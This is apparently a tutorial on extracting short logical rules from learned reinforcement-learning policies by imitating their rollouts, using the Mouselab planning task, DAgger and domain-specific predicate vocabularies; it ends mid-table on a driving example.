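# Extracting Readable Logical Rules from a Learned Policy by Imitating Its Rollouts

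## Policies, rollouts and logical rules: the basic ideas

Rule extraction produces a short, readable description of how a machine has learned to act. The machine's *policy* is the learned function that gives the action to take in each situation, or a probability for each action. A trained program usually stores its policy as a long list of numbers, which makes its actions hard to explain. To extract rules, a researcher runs the policy many times, records each situation and the action taken, and searches a small logical language for a short formula that picks out the same actions. The formula is an approximation, so anyone who relies on it needs to know how closely it matches the policy and how well it performs when used to choose actions.

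### States, actions and returns

Most of these policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step the program observes a *state* (the relevant facts at that moment) and selects an *action*. The action changes the state and brings a *reward*, a number that can be negative. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state from a given state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

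A deterministic policy $\pi$ assigns one action to each state. A stochastic policy assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in state $s$. One complete run of a policy, recorded as state-action pairs, is a *rollout*, and the total reward from the run is its *return*:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

A $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, while $\gamma = 1$ makes the return a plain sum of the rewards. Most tasks involve chance, so researchers compare policies by their average return over many rollouts.

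*Imitation learning* looks for a policy that reproduces recorded behaviour. The record consists of *demonstrations*, which are pairs of a state and the action that followed. The learner learns to predict the action from the state, much as a spam filter learns from labelled emails to predict the label. The fitting does not require rewards. In a simple recent example, *ReShap* (2026) runs a trained policy for a set number of episodes, records every visited state with its action, and fits decision trees and regression models to the whole record.

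The labels in such a record are exact, since the policy itself supplies them, but they cover only the states that the policy visits. A mistake by the imitation can take it to states outside the record. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for readable programs that drive a simulated racing car. A half-finished program may steer into a wall, where the neural policy never goes, so a recording of the neural policy doesn't show what to do there. The researchers therefore ran the program too, and looked up the neural policy's action in the new situations.

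### A tree with twelve hidden rewards

The running example comes from psychology. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder (2023) recount in *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* that Payne and colleagues introduced Mouselab in 1988 to study how people choose between gambles. The payoffs are hidden until the person clicks to reveal them, so the sequence of clicks is a trace of what the person considered. In 2017 Callaway and colleagues turned Mouselab into a planning task, *Mouselab-MDP*, by replacing the single choice with a route through a network.

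Here the network is a tree that the player climbs. The start connects to three first-level nodes. Each of those has one node above it, and each of these has two leaves above it, which makes 12 nodes and six possible routes. Every node hides a reward, and the player collects the rewards along one route. Before moving, the player may click on nodes to reveal what they hold, at a fee of 1 per click. In the "increasing variance" version the stakes grow with height:

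| Level | Nodes | Possible rewards, equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | -4, -2, 2, 4 |
| 2 | 3 | -8, -4, 4, 8 |
| 3 (leaves) | 6 | -48, -24, 24, 48 |

The values at each level average out to zero, so a hidden node is worth 0 to a player who has to guess.

The interesting decisions come before the climb. A state is what the player has seen so far, and an action is either a click or the decision to stop. Each click brings a reward of -1, and stopping brings the expected total of the best route, given what is on view. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, call a problem of this kind a metalevel MDP, because its actions are steps in working out what to do. Here is one run, with the leaves numbered 1 to 6 from the left:

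| Step | What the player has seen | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | click leaf 3 | -24 |
| 2 | leaf 3 | click leaf 6 | 24 |
| 3 | leaves 3 and 6 | click leaf 1 | 48 |
| 4 | leaves 1, 3 and 6 | stop | climb to leaf 1 |

The route to leaf 1 is worth 48 plus the value of two hidden nodes, which average 0. Three clicks cost 3, so the expected return is 45. The actual return can range from 33 to 57, depending on the hidden nodes. No other leaf can beat 48, so another click is unlikely to reveal enough to justify its fee.

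### What a list of weights leaves out

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) calls a trained policy "a dense numerical object". A neural network's choice of action depends on many weights at once, and no single weight stands for a reason. It is easy to compute what the network does in one state, but much harder to establish what it does in every state of some kind. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes such checks on neural networks as typically very inefficient, if not infeasible.

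A policy can also be unreadable because of its size, even without a network. Skirzyński and colleagues could compute the optimal policy for the Mouselab tree exactly, using dynamic programming, but by their count it covers $4^{12}$ states, over 16 million. That is the number of ways to fill twelve nodes with four values each. Counting "still hidden" as a fifth value gives $5^{12}$, about 244 million.

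A person given the instruction "click leaves until you find a 48" can predict the next move without a computer. This property is usually called *simulatability*, and *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) measures it with proxies that need no human readers. Simulatability depends on a policy's length as well as its form. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, insist that a policy must be compact enough to read and simulate. A decision tree with hundreds of branches is explicit but too large for a person to read or simulate.

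Rules meant for auditing can be longer, because a machine can check them. Bastani and colleagues trained decision trees to imitate neural policies and then checked the trees with standard logic solvers. For a toy version of the video game Pong, they found a counterexample to the claim that the tree never loses. They then made the paddle slightly longer and proved the claim for the altered game.

People can also follow a rule themselves. In an experiment with 157 participants on the increasing variance tree, Skirzyński and colleagues gave about half of them a flowchart of the extracted strategy. Median agreement between a participant's clicks and the strategy was 74.1% with the flowchart and 46.6% without it. The flowchart group earned a bonus for following the flowchart, while the other group earned one for scoring points, so pay may explain part of that gap. But the flowchart group also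 had a higher median expected score, 36.80 compared with 33.25.

A person or another program can also correct a rule. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents extracted programs that people can edit by hand. Garrido-Merchán automated the editing, keeping a change only when it raised the return. He tested this on a small key-and-door task, using source policies whose training he had stopped early. The edited rules beat the source policy in all fifteen training runs.

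### From yes-or-no tests to a policy

The building block of a rule is the *predicate*, a yes-or-no test on a state and an action. In symbols it is a function $f(s,a)$ with value 1 or 0. Three predicates are enough for the run in the table:

- *observed*: the player has already revealed this node
- *leaf*: this node is at the top of the tree
- *48 seen*: some revealed node shows a 48

The last one ignores the action and looks only at the state. A *domain-specific language*, or DSL, is a fixed set of predicates and ways of combining them. Its designer decides in advance what the rules can express. Without a predicate about high rewards, no search could find the instruction to stop at a 48. The definitions here follow *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2019), which studies games played by clicking on a grid. Its predicates are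 small programs, such as one that tests whether the cell to the right of the click holds a certain value.

The rules take *disjunctive normal form*, or DNF, in which AND joins tests into groups and OR joins the groups:

$$h(s,a) = (f_{1,1} \wedge \dots \wedge f_{1,n_1}) \vee \dots \vee (f_{m,1} \wedge \dots \wedge f_{m,n_m})$$

Any test may carry a NOT. An action passes if it satisfies every test in at least one group. The run in the table fits a formula with a single group:

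**NOT observed AND leaf AND NOT 48 seen**

Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder (2021) use this formula as a worked example in the preprint of their work on human planning. They also give one with two groups, for a player who begins with the first-level nodes and then clicks anywhere: (NOT observed AND first-level AND NOT all first-level nodes observed) OR (NOT observed AND all first-level nodes observed). The OR lets a single formula cover both phases of the run.

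The closest predicate in their actual vocabulary is true when the *previous* click revealed the maximum. The two versions agree for anyone who obeys the rule, since that player stops at the first 48. They differ only if someone keeps clicking after a 48 and finds a lower value, because the previous-click version would then permit clicking leaves again.

A formula only sorts actions into allowed and refused. To get a policy out of it, Silver and colleagues choose uniformly at random among the allowed actions:

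$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{h(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} h(s,a')}$$

This is the *rule policy*. At the start of the run all six leaves pass, so each has probability 1/6. After the first click five remain, at 1/5 each, and after the second four remain, at 1/4 each. Then the 48 appears and every click fails. Silver and colleagues choose at random from all actions when no action satisfies the formula. In the Mouselab work, the policy stops when every click fails, which is what this task needs.

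Choosing uniformly makes sense if the source policy, the learned policy being described, chooses equally often among several good actions. But it loses information, because a source policy that picks one leaf nine times in ten gets the same formula as one that picks every leaf equally often. It also complicates *fidelity*, which measures how often the rule policy and the source policy choose the same action over a stated set of states. The rule policy opens with leaf 3 in only one run out of six, but that low match is harmless if the source policy also picked its first leaf at random.

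The return gives a second opinion, and in this task one can work it out by hand. Each leaf holds a 48 with probability 1/4, so all six miss with probability $(3/4)^6$, or about 0.178. The rule policy makes about 3.29 clicks on average. When no 48 turns up, the best of the six leaves is worth about 19.75 on average. That gives

$$0.822 \times 48 + 0.178 \times 19.75 - 3.29 \approx 39.7$$

points per run. Skirzyński and colleagues report 39.97 for the optimal policy. Three short tests therefore recover nearly all of what a policy over hundreds of millions of states can earn, though the tree is an unusually kind case, since most of the money sits in one layer.

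### Fresh behaviour on demand

A policy is *generative*, meaning that it can produce new behaviour whenever someone runs it, unlike a log of past behaviour. This difference matters most when the behaviour comes from people. In the planning experiment that Skirzyński and colleagues analysed, 180 participants played 30 rounds each, so there were at most 5,400 click sequences to learn from and no way to find out what a participant would have clicked in a state that never came up.

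To solve this, they sorted the people's click sequences into groups and fitted each group with a softmax policy, which scores every possible click by weighted features and turns the scores into probabilities. They then ran these policies and learned the rules from the rollouts. The search used 128 demonstrations from each fitted policy, and they estimated the return of a candidate formula from 10,000 rollouts. A policy from reinforcement learning can already be run, so the fitting step is unnecessary.

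However, the extra data add no evidence about the participants. If a fitted policy misrepresents its group, more rollouts only give a more precise picture of that misrepresentation. A rule can therefore be faithful to the fitted policy without being faithful to the participants.

### The pipeline and where it came from

The researcher first trains a policy, or fits one to recorded behaviour, and collects rollouts from it. The researcher then writes a DSL for the task. A program evaluates every predicate in the DSL on each recorded state-action pair, and on actions the policy passed over, producing a row of true and false values for each. A search then looks for a short formula that accepts the rows for actions the policy took and rejects the rows for actions it passed over. The researcher runs the resulting rule policy in the task and compares its return with that of the source policy. If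 the formula falls short, the researcher may repeat the search on a part of the record that is easier to describe, or may need to add predicates to the DSL. A formula that passes must still be turned into a flowchart or a set of sentences before most people can use it.

In 2018, Verma and colleagues used a neural policy to guide a search for driving programs, and found one whose acceleration rule uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. The program completed laps but did not perform as well as the network. The same year, Bastani and colleagues published VIPER, a method for extracting decision trees. In 2019, Silver and colleagues learned DNF formulas over a DSL from as few as one to five demonstrations of a game. Skirzyński and colleagues built on that method in AI-Interpret, submitted in 2020 and published in 2021, which describes learned policies with formulas that must stay within a maximum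 length and reach a minimum return. Human-Interpret, released as a preprint in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023, applied AI-Interpret to policies fitted to human clicks.

Work on the same approach continues. Garrido-Merchán turns neural policies into programs in Prolog, a logic programming language. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) learn logical rules from runs recorded at different stages of training to track how a policy changes.

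## Preparing the learned policy and sampling its behaviour

Before searching for rules, the researcher needs a source policy that a computer can run at will. A machine-learned policy is ready once training ends, but if the source is a log of human behaviour, someone must first fit a policy to it. The researcher must then decide whether to imitate the policy as it is or a tidied version, and which states to record its actions in. These choices limit what the rules can be faithful to, however good the later search is.

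### Starting from a trained policy

The training method determines whether the finished policy provides a value for each action or only a probability. Dynamic programming computes the exact value $Q(s,a)$ of each action in each state, which is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. Skirzyński and colleagues used it to obtain their Mouselab policies. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the same kind of value with a neural network, and VIPER, the tree-extraction method of Bastani and colleagues, uses a DQN as its source. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a network to output a probability for each action. Garrido-Merchán used PPO, so his source policies were stochastic. A high probability means that the network favours an action, but that action may not be the most valuable one.

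The researcher then freezes the policy by stopping all training. If the policy kept learning during the recording, early and late demonstrations could contradict each other, and no single rule would fit both.

Skirzyński and colleagues ran the policy on three versions of the Mouselab tree and kept 64 demonstrations for each. They point out that converting the table of exact values directly would produce an overwhelming number of rules, even for a fraction of the states.

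A frozen policy is still useful after the recording because, unlike a log of human clicks, it lets the researcher look up ratings for the actions that were not taken. Suppose the policy first clicks leaf 3 when the other five leaves are equally good. The original method of Silver and colleagues treats every action not taken as a counterexample, so the search would learn that clicking leaf 6 was wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues count an action as a counterexample only if the policy rates it below its best one.

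### Fitting policies to recorded clicks

The 180 participants in the planning experiment did not all plan in the same way, and a single policy fitted to everyone would describe an average that perhaps nobody followed. Human-Interpret therefore fits a separate softmax policy to each of $K$ clusters of click sequences. In the form that Skirzyński and colleagues use, an action's score is $w_i \cdot f(s,a)$ and its probability is

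$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(w_i \cdot f(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(w_i \cdot f(s,a')\big)}$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is a list of 19 numbers describing action $a$ in state $s$, and $w_i$ is the list of 19 weights that defines cluster $i$. The features include the node's depth, whether it is a leaf, how many of its siblings the player has seen, and whether the previous click revealed the highest possible reward. One feature is -1 for every click and 0 for stopping, so a higher weight on it makes clicking less likely.

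Suppose only one leaf is still hidden, so the player can click it or stop. The weights are 3 on "leaf", 1 on the click feature, and 0 on everything else. Clicking scores $3 - 1 = 2$ and stopping scores 0. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, the policy clicks with probability $7.39/8.39 \approx 0.88$ and stops with probability 0.12. Doubling both nonzero weights would raise the probability of clicking to 0.98. Scaling up all the weights by the same factor preserves their ratios, which determine the preferred action, but makes the policy choose that action more consistently.

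Fitting these policies is circular, because the weights depend on which sequences belong together, and the grouping depends on the weights. Expectation-maximisation (EM) is the usual way around this. Starting from a rough guess, it alternates between two steps:

1. Compute how well each cluster's current policy predicts each click sequence, and divide the sequence among the clusters accordingly.
2. Refit each cluster's weights, counting each sequence in proportion to its share in that cluster.

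The algorithm stops when another round barely improves the fit. It needs the number of clusters, $K$, as an input, so the researchers tried every $K$ from 1 to 20. After extracting the rules, they chose among the results by how well the finished descriptions predicted people's clicks.

The objective that Skirzyński and colleagues print for the clustering is odd. With $C$ for a click sequence, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ for the state and action at its step $t$, it amounts to:

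$$M = \sum_{C} \sum_{t} \Big( \pi_1(a_t \mid s_t) + \dots + \pi_K(a_t \mid s_t) \Big)$$

This adds up the probabilities of all recorded actions under all clusters. Taken literally, it cannot produce clusters at all. Each policy contributes its own separate sum over the whole data set, and these sums are the same function of the weights, so every cluster would have the same best weights. The procedure did find different strategies, which suggests that the formula is shorthand for something else. A standard mixture likelihood would be

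$$L = \prod_{C} \Big( \rho_1 \prod_{t} \pi_1(a_t \mid s_t) + \dots + \rho_K \prod_{t} \pi_K(a_t \mid s_t) \Big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of sequences that belong to cluster $i$. Each product over $t$ is the probability that one policy would make all the choices in the sequence.

The difference matters even for a single sequence of three actions. Suppose policy A gives each action probability 0.5, while policy B gives them 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. Adding the probabilities gives B the higher score, 1.81 to 1.5. Multiplying them gives A the higher score, 0.125 to 0.0081, because B makes the third action very unlikely. With equal shares, EM would assign about 94% of this sequence to A. The researchers do multiply over the steps of a sequence later in the same work, when they score the finished descriptions against people's clicks.

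The features are separate from the predicates used to write the rules, although some of the 19 features come from the same source as the predicates. If the features cannot express a habit, it is lost when the policy is fitted, and no choice of predicates can recover it. The policy can also fit people's behaviour poorly. For one cluster, the rule "do not click" matched the softmax policy perfectly but matched the people's own clicks poorly.

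### Keeping only the top-scoring actions

Human-Interpret first replaces each softmax policy with one that chooses uniformly among the actions tied for the highest probability. In the example above, 0.88 and 0.12 become 1 and 0. The 128 demonstrations given to the rule search for each cluster come from these top-action policies.

The obvious benefit is less noise. If each decision avoids a slip with probability 0.88, a run of ten decisions has no slips only about 28% of the time. Most demonstrations would therefore contain an action that is consistent with no sensible short rule, and the search would have to fit it or discard it.

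But the reduction removes deliberate mixtures along with slips. A player might, after finding a 24, stop there in four rounds out of ten and otherwise keep clicking. A good softmax fit would give stopping a probability of 0.4 in that state, but the top-action version never stops there, so the habit doesn't appear in the rules. The reduction also turns weak preferences into certain choices. Scores of 0.1 and 0 mean a split of roughly 52 to 48, but after the reduction the first action is always chosen.

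How the reduction treats ties also affects the rules. At the start of a Mouselab run, all six leaves have identical features, so they tie exactly and the top-action policy still picks among them at random. Garrido-Merchán breaks ties by a fixed order, which leaves exactly one action per state and suits his ordered rule lists. In Mouselab, a fixed order would make the policy start with the same leaf every time, and the search would look for rules that distinguish that leaf from the others.

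The two versions of a policy can also earn different returns. Either can earn more, because the top-action version always takes the action the policy picks most often, whether or not it is the best one. Suppose a policy makes a single choice between an action worth 1 point and an action worth nothing. If it picks the good action 88% of the time, it earns 0.88 on average, and its top-action version earns 1. If it picks the good action 40% of the time, it earns 0.4 on average, and its top-action version earns 0.

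In Garrido-Merchán's key-and-door task, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The top-action version of the policy, which always takes the most probable action, performed worse than the stochastic policy throughout training. The gap was widest where he had capped training at 299,008 steps. There, the top-action version's average return was about 0.47 lower, with a best possible return of 0.81, and it reached the goal in only about 70% of runs. Looping is a likely cause. Because the grid is deterministic, a policy with one fixed action per state repeats itself forever once it returns to a state, whereas a policy that chooses randomly eventually leaves the loop.

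The return of both versions is therefore worth measuring before any rule search begins. Otherwise, a drop in return caused by this step will look like a failure of the rules. Any fidelity figure should also be reported with the version it refers to.

### How small errors compound

The simplest record is a set of the source policy's own rollouts. If the imitation takes a wrong action and reaches a state outside that record, it is likely to go wrong again. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that, because these errors compound, the bound on the loss grows with the square of the task's length.

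The bound appears in a convenient form in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Consider a task of $T$ steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost, so that lower is better. Suppose the imitation $\hat{\pi}$ differs from the source policy $\pi$ with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the states that the *source policy* visits. Then

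$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

At each of the $T$ steps, the chance of a first mistake is about $\varepsilon$ on average. After that mistake, the imitation may not recover, and may incur the full cost of 1 on every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. The extra cost is therefore at most about $T \times \varepsilon \times T$. This bound is tight, since the extra cost does grow this way in some tasks.

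Ross and colleagues get a better bound by measuring the error in the states that the *imitation* visits. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the source policy takes over straight afterwards. Then

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi) + uT\varepsilon$$

Each step now contributes at most $u\varepsilon$, because the error rate already includes whatever happens after earlier mistakes. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $u = 2$, the two bounds compare as follows:

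| Steps | Error measured on the source policy's states | Error measured on the imitation's states |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.4 |

If the source policy can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant, but if one mistake ruins the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the quadratic bound returns. Mouselab has both kinds of mistake. A needless click loses at most the 1 point charged for it when the optimal policy takes over, but stopping before the first click is final and forfeits the whole expected return of about 40.

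Later theory is less pessimistic. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies imitation from rollouts alone, using the negative log-probability of each recorded action as the training loss. It proves that, with this loss and a deterministic source policy, the shortfall in return grows only linearly with task length. For stochastic source policies, quadratic growth can still be unavoidable. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the normalised shortfall did not grow with longer runs.

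Much of this may not carry over to short rules. The linear result needs one policy that applies at every time step, which a formula satisfies. But it also assumes that the candidate policies include the source policy, and a small logical language usually can't express a neural network's policy. The logarithmic loss is also a problem, because a rule policy gives probability 0 to every action it excludes, so a single demonstration of an excluded action makes the loss infinite. For rule extraction, the older warning therefore still seems the safer guide, at least in long tasks.

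### Choosing which states to record

The linear bound suggests a remedy: collect the states that the imitation itself reaches. Ross and colleagues turned this into DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. Run the source policy, record its state-action pairs, and train a first imitation on them.
2. Run the imitation and record the states it visits.
3. Look up what the source policy would do in each of those states, and add these pairs to the record.
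4. Train a new imitation on the whole record and return to step 2.

At the end, the researcher keeps the imitation that does best on validation data. The source policy can optionally take some of the actions in step 2, because the first imitations may make mistakes that lead to states later ones never reach. In the experiments of Ross and colleagues, the plain version often did best. The guarantee has the linear form above, with $\varepsilon$ replaced by the smallest average error that any single candidate policy can achieve over the states collected in all the rounds. More rounds won't help if no short formula can fit those states.

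How much DAgger helps depends on the task. Garrido-Merchán extracted rule lists for three control problems, dividing each measurement into 2 to 12 bins. In LunarLander, where a craft has to land softly, rules learned from the network's own rollouts crashed the craft at every bin count, with returns between -467 and -240, even though their agreement with the network on held-out states rose as the bins became finer. With DAgger, the return climbed from -201 at 2 bins to 155 at 12, compared with 221 for the network. These figures come from only five training runs, but the gap between the results with and without DAgger is very large. DAgger gave a modest improvement in CartPole, which involves balancing a pole. It made almost no difference in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, a task he describes as locally self-correcting.

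DAgger needs a source policy that can supply an action in any state. A frozen network can do this, and so can a policy fitted to human clicks. But in states that no participant reached, the fitted policy's actions are extrapolated from its weights, and DAgger would query it in exactly such states. For human data, it is therefore more cautious to use the fitted policy's own rollouts. Runs in Mouselab have little room to drift, because each has at most twelve useful clicks and the decision to stop.

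If the environment is small and fully known, the researcher can take a *census* of its states instead of sampling them. A program starts from every possible initial state, adds every state that any action could lead to, and repeats until it finds no new states. For the key-and-door task, this gave Garrido-Merchán 16,944 states, and he recorded the source policy's top action in each. Because an imitation can't reach a state outside this record, he could calculate its disagreement with the source policy exactly.

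The states in a census still need weights, because if they all count equally, a position that arises once in a million runs influences the rules as much as the starting position. Garrido-Merchán therefore also kept rollouts and weighted each state by how often the source policy visits it. VIPER also weights states, but by a different measure. However, weighting by visits brings back a blind spot, because a state that the source policy never visits gets a weight of zero. Disagreement there adds nothing to the weighted total, even if the rule policy visits that state often.

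| States recorded | Where it suits | How a bad choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| The source policy's rollouts | Short runs, mistakes that are easy to undo, policies fitted to human data | High or rising agreement on the source policy's states, but a poor return for the rule policy |
| States reached by the imitation (DAgger) | Long runs, costly mistakes, too many states to list | Agreement on the source policy's own states falls from round to round, as early blunders fill the record |
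| A census | A known environment with perhaps tens of thousands of states | The formula grows long to cover states that hardly any run reaches |

A quick check for drift is to measure agreement twice, over the states the source policy visits and over those the rule policy visits. If the first figure is high and the second low, the record covers the wrong states. If both are low, a different record probably won't help, and the vocabulary or the permitted formula length is more likely the cause. If both are high but the return is poor, this suggests that the few remaining disagreements fall where a mistake greatly reduces the return, such as the decision to stop. Rollouts can also miss rare behaviour, and neither figure will show this if the test runs miss it too.

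## Choosing the vocabulary in which the rules are written

After recording the rollouts, the researcher writes the predicates from which the search will build its rules. More rollouts cannot make up for a missing predicate, because if every predicate has the same value for two clicks, no formula can distinguish them, even if the source policy does. Suppose a Mouselab player always clicks the leftmost leaf first. At the start of a run, *observed*, *leaf* and *48 seen* have the same values for all six leaves, so the closest available rule is "click any leaf".

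### Building a DSL step by step

Skirzyński and colleagues sketch how they would build a DSL for the original Mouselab task of choosing between gambles. They also propose a way to refine their existing vocabulary for the tree. Together these give a procedure of five steps:

1. Study the task to establish what the player can see and do. A predicate should use only information that the source policy also has, so a Mouselab predicate may not look at hidden rewards.
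2. Collect the strategies that researchers believe people use, and list the elementary operations in them. These operations become the first predicates.
3. Describe the environment more broadly, including properties that no known strategy uses. For gambles, these might be "the most promising gamble", "the least explored gamble" or "the attribute the player knows least about".
4. Extract rules with this DSL and compare them with a separate analysis of the same behaviour.
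5. Add predicates for whatever is missing and return to step 4.

They expect a few rounds to produce a DSL that covers most of the strategies people use on the tree. Step 3 allows for unexpected strategies, because a DSL made only from the parts of known strategies would mostly yield those same strategies.

### The Mouselab vocabulary

For AI-Interpret, Skirzyński and colleagues started from 41 predicates of three kinds, and they later reused the DSL for the human planning data.

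| Kind | Number | What it describes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 14 | The node that the player might click | It is a leaf; the player has already revealed it |
| General | 15 | What the player has seen so far, including the latest click | All leaves are visible; the previous click revealed the highest possible reward; stopping now would bring at least 15 |
| Comparative | 12 | How the node compares with others in a group | It is the deepest; its parent shows the highest value |

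A comparative predicate makes no sense alone, since a node can only be "the deepest" of some group. Two operators supply the group. *Among(A, B)* is true if the node satisfies A and also satisfies B when compared with all the other nodes that satisfy A. *All(A, B)* is true if every node that satisfies A also satisfies B. Here is one example of each:

- *Among(not observed, deepest)* means "this node is on the highest level that still has hidden nodes". At the start it is true of the six leaves. Once the player has revealed all six, it becomes true of the three second-level nodes, whereas "NOT observed AND leaf" is then false everywhere.
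- *All(not observed, deepest)* means "all the hidden nodes are on the same level". It is false at the start, when there are hidden nodes on three levels. It becomes true once the player has revealed, for example, everything below the leaves.

The researchers combined these pieces with a context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules for building expressions. The grammar allows NOT, pairs of base predicates joined by AND, comparisons inside "among" or "all", and a fixed list of numbers for thresholds. It generated 14,206 tests. It also gives each test a starting probability, because the alternatives at each rewriting step are equally likely. A test that needs one choice out of 10 and then one out of 4 starts at 1/40, so tests that take more steps to build usually start with lower probabilities.

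A large vocabulary can take a long time to evaluate. In the human planning study, the program needed up to an hour per cluster just to evaluate every test on the recorded states. Many tests are also indistinguishable when the record is short. On the "constant variance" tree, where every level has the same range of rewards, ten runs of AI-Interpret on the same 8 demonstrations gave ten different results. With 64 demonstrations, all ten runs agreed.

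Some tests cannot be told apart however long the record is. In this tree, "on level 3" and "leaf" describe the same nodes, and Skirzyński and colleagues found strategies from different runs that differed only in which of the two they used. On a taller tree, the two tests would select different nodes. The data from this tree fit both equally well, so the designer should drop the test that would generalise badly.

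None of the three flowcharts that Skirzyński and colleagues gave to their participants contains an "all" test, and Human-Interpret deletes such tests from a formula before turning it into step-by-step instructions.

### A strategy that the DSL could not express

Before Human-Interpret, Jain and colleagues had analysed the same click data by hand. In the third most important of the frequent strategies they listed, used in about 6% of trials, participants click the leaves in random order and stop after two second-highest rewards in a row (two 24s in the increasing variance tree). Skirzyński and colleagues did not recover this strategy, and attributed the failure to the DSL's lack of a predicate for the second-highest reward.

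Their published grammar suggests that the vocabulary lacked more than a predicate for the second-highest reward. The grammar includes a test for whether the previous click revealed a positive value. The only positive values on a leaf are 24 and 48, so for someone who clicks only leaves, "previous click positive AND NOT previous click the maximum" already picks out a 24. But no test looks back more than one click, so the vocabulary cannot express "in a row". A predicate for the second-highest reward would have to cover the last two clicks to capture this strategy.

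Adding that predicate might not have been enough, because none of the softmax policies' 19 features records two 24s in a row either. When a habit is missing from the rules, the researcher needs to check both the features and the predicates.

When the vocabulary lacks a needed predicate, AI-Interpret usually still produces a formula. It sets aside the demonstrations it cannot describe and fits the formula to the rest, so the typical result is a clear rule that lacks a condition. One of the five strategies in the final output was to click the leaves sibling by sibling, without the condition for stopping early that a very similar strategy on the manual list had. Skirzyński and colleagues infer that the search had dropped the relevant demonstrations because the DSL could not describe them. The incomplete rule still passed their filter, which keeps a strategy only if at least seven of ten runs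 find it. Repeating the search does not reveal a missing predicate, because every run uses the same vocabulary.

Skirzyński and colleagues describe three other warning signs:

- The search finds no acceptable formula, even after setting aside the demonstrations that are hardest to describe.
- A formula fits the part of the record used to learn it but excludes an action in the part held back for checking. This can happen if the predicates are too specific or too general.
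- Sorting the demonstrations into more and smaller groups never makes the groups much easier to describe.

Each sign can have another cause, such as a tight limit on formula length. A more direct check uses the table of true and false values that the search already needs. A program can look in this table for two identical rows, one for an action the policy took and one for an action it rated as worse. No formula over these predicates, however long, can separate such a pair. The researcher can then compare the two situations to see what distinguishes them.

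### Coordinates and relations

A vocabulary can identify things by position, as in "column 3, row 5", or by relation, as in "the door is straight ahead". Garrido-Merchán compared the two on DoorKey, a second key-and-door task from the MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds. He extracted rules from a policy on an 8×8 grid and ran them unchanged on grids of other sizes.

The relational rules took the form of nine Prolog clauses, each of which is an if-then rule. They scored 0.947 on a 6×6 grid and 0.988 on a 16×16 grid, where 1 is the upper limit and each figure is an average over the middle half of the results. Decision trees that used cell coordinates did as well on the 8×8 grid, but their return was zero at every other size. (MiniGrid deducts points for the share of the time limit used, and larger grids have longer limits, which probably explains the higher score on the larger grid.)

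The coordinates failed because a branch such as "in column 3, row 5, turn left" is useful only if the walls, key and door are where they were during training. The relational vocabulary has simple tests such as "facing the key" and "carrying the key", and a predicate called *nav* that returns the next action on a shortest path to a given object. With *nav*, the single clause "if A is the next action towards the goal, do A" can cover every position on every grid. Because A is a variable, the rule doesn't need separate versions for turning left, turning right and moving forward.

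However, to evaluate *nav*, the program searches the grid for a shortest path, taking account of the walls and the locked door. The nine clauses determine which object to head for and when to pick up or unlock something, while the predicate plans the route. The comparison with the coordinate trees therefore combines two differences, since those trees used positions instead of relations and had no built-in route planner. Garrido-Merchán concludes that the relational representation, not the choice between a tree and a logic program, lets the policy work across grid sizes. This seems right as far as it goes, but a reader of the nine clauses learns little about how the original network finds its way around a wall.

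A powerful predicate is a reasonable choice for showing which goals the policy pursues and in what order, but a poor one for showing how the policy navigates, because that answer then comes from the designer's code. The documentation of a domain-specific language (DSL) should therefore state what each predicate computes as well as its name.

Relational rules also need objects to relate. In the pole-balancing task, the state is only four measurements, so the vocabulary shrinks to tests such as "this measurement is at least t". The relational form doesn't help there, and the number of rules needed to match the policy closely can grow exponentially with the number of measurements.

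The Mouselab vocabulary is mostly relational. No predicate refers specifically to leaf 3, and the rule about stopping at a 48 could apply to a tree with different stakes because it tests for the highest possible value. The tests on the value of stopping are less portable because they use fixed thresholds between -30 and 30, which would be of little use in a tree with rewards in the thousands.

### A vocabulary for driving through an intersection

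Veronese and colleagues call the translation from raw states to predicates a *feature map*. Their running example is a driving simulator in which a car has to cross an intersection without hitting anyone. The raw state covers up to fifteen vehicles, with six numbers for the position, velocity and heading of each. The feature map reduces these 90 numbers to six predicates:

| Predicate | True when |
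|---|---|
| *obs_is_far* | A given vehicle is more than a given distance away |
| *obs_is_close* | A given vehicle is less than a given distance away |
| *obs_is_crossing* | A given vehicle is crossing the intersection |
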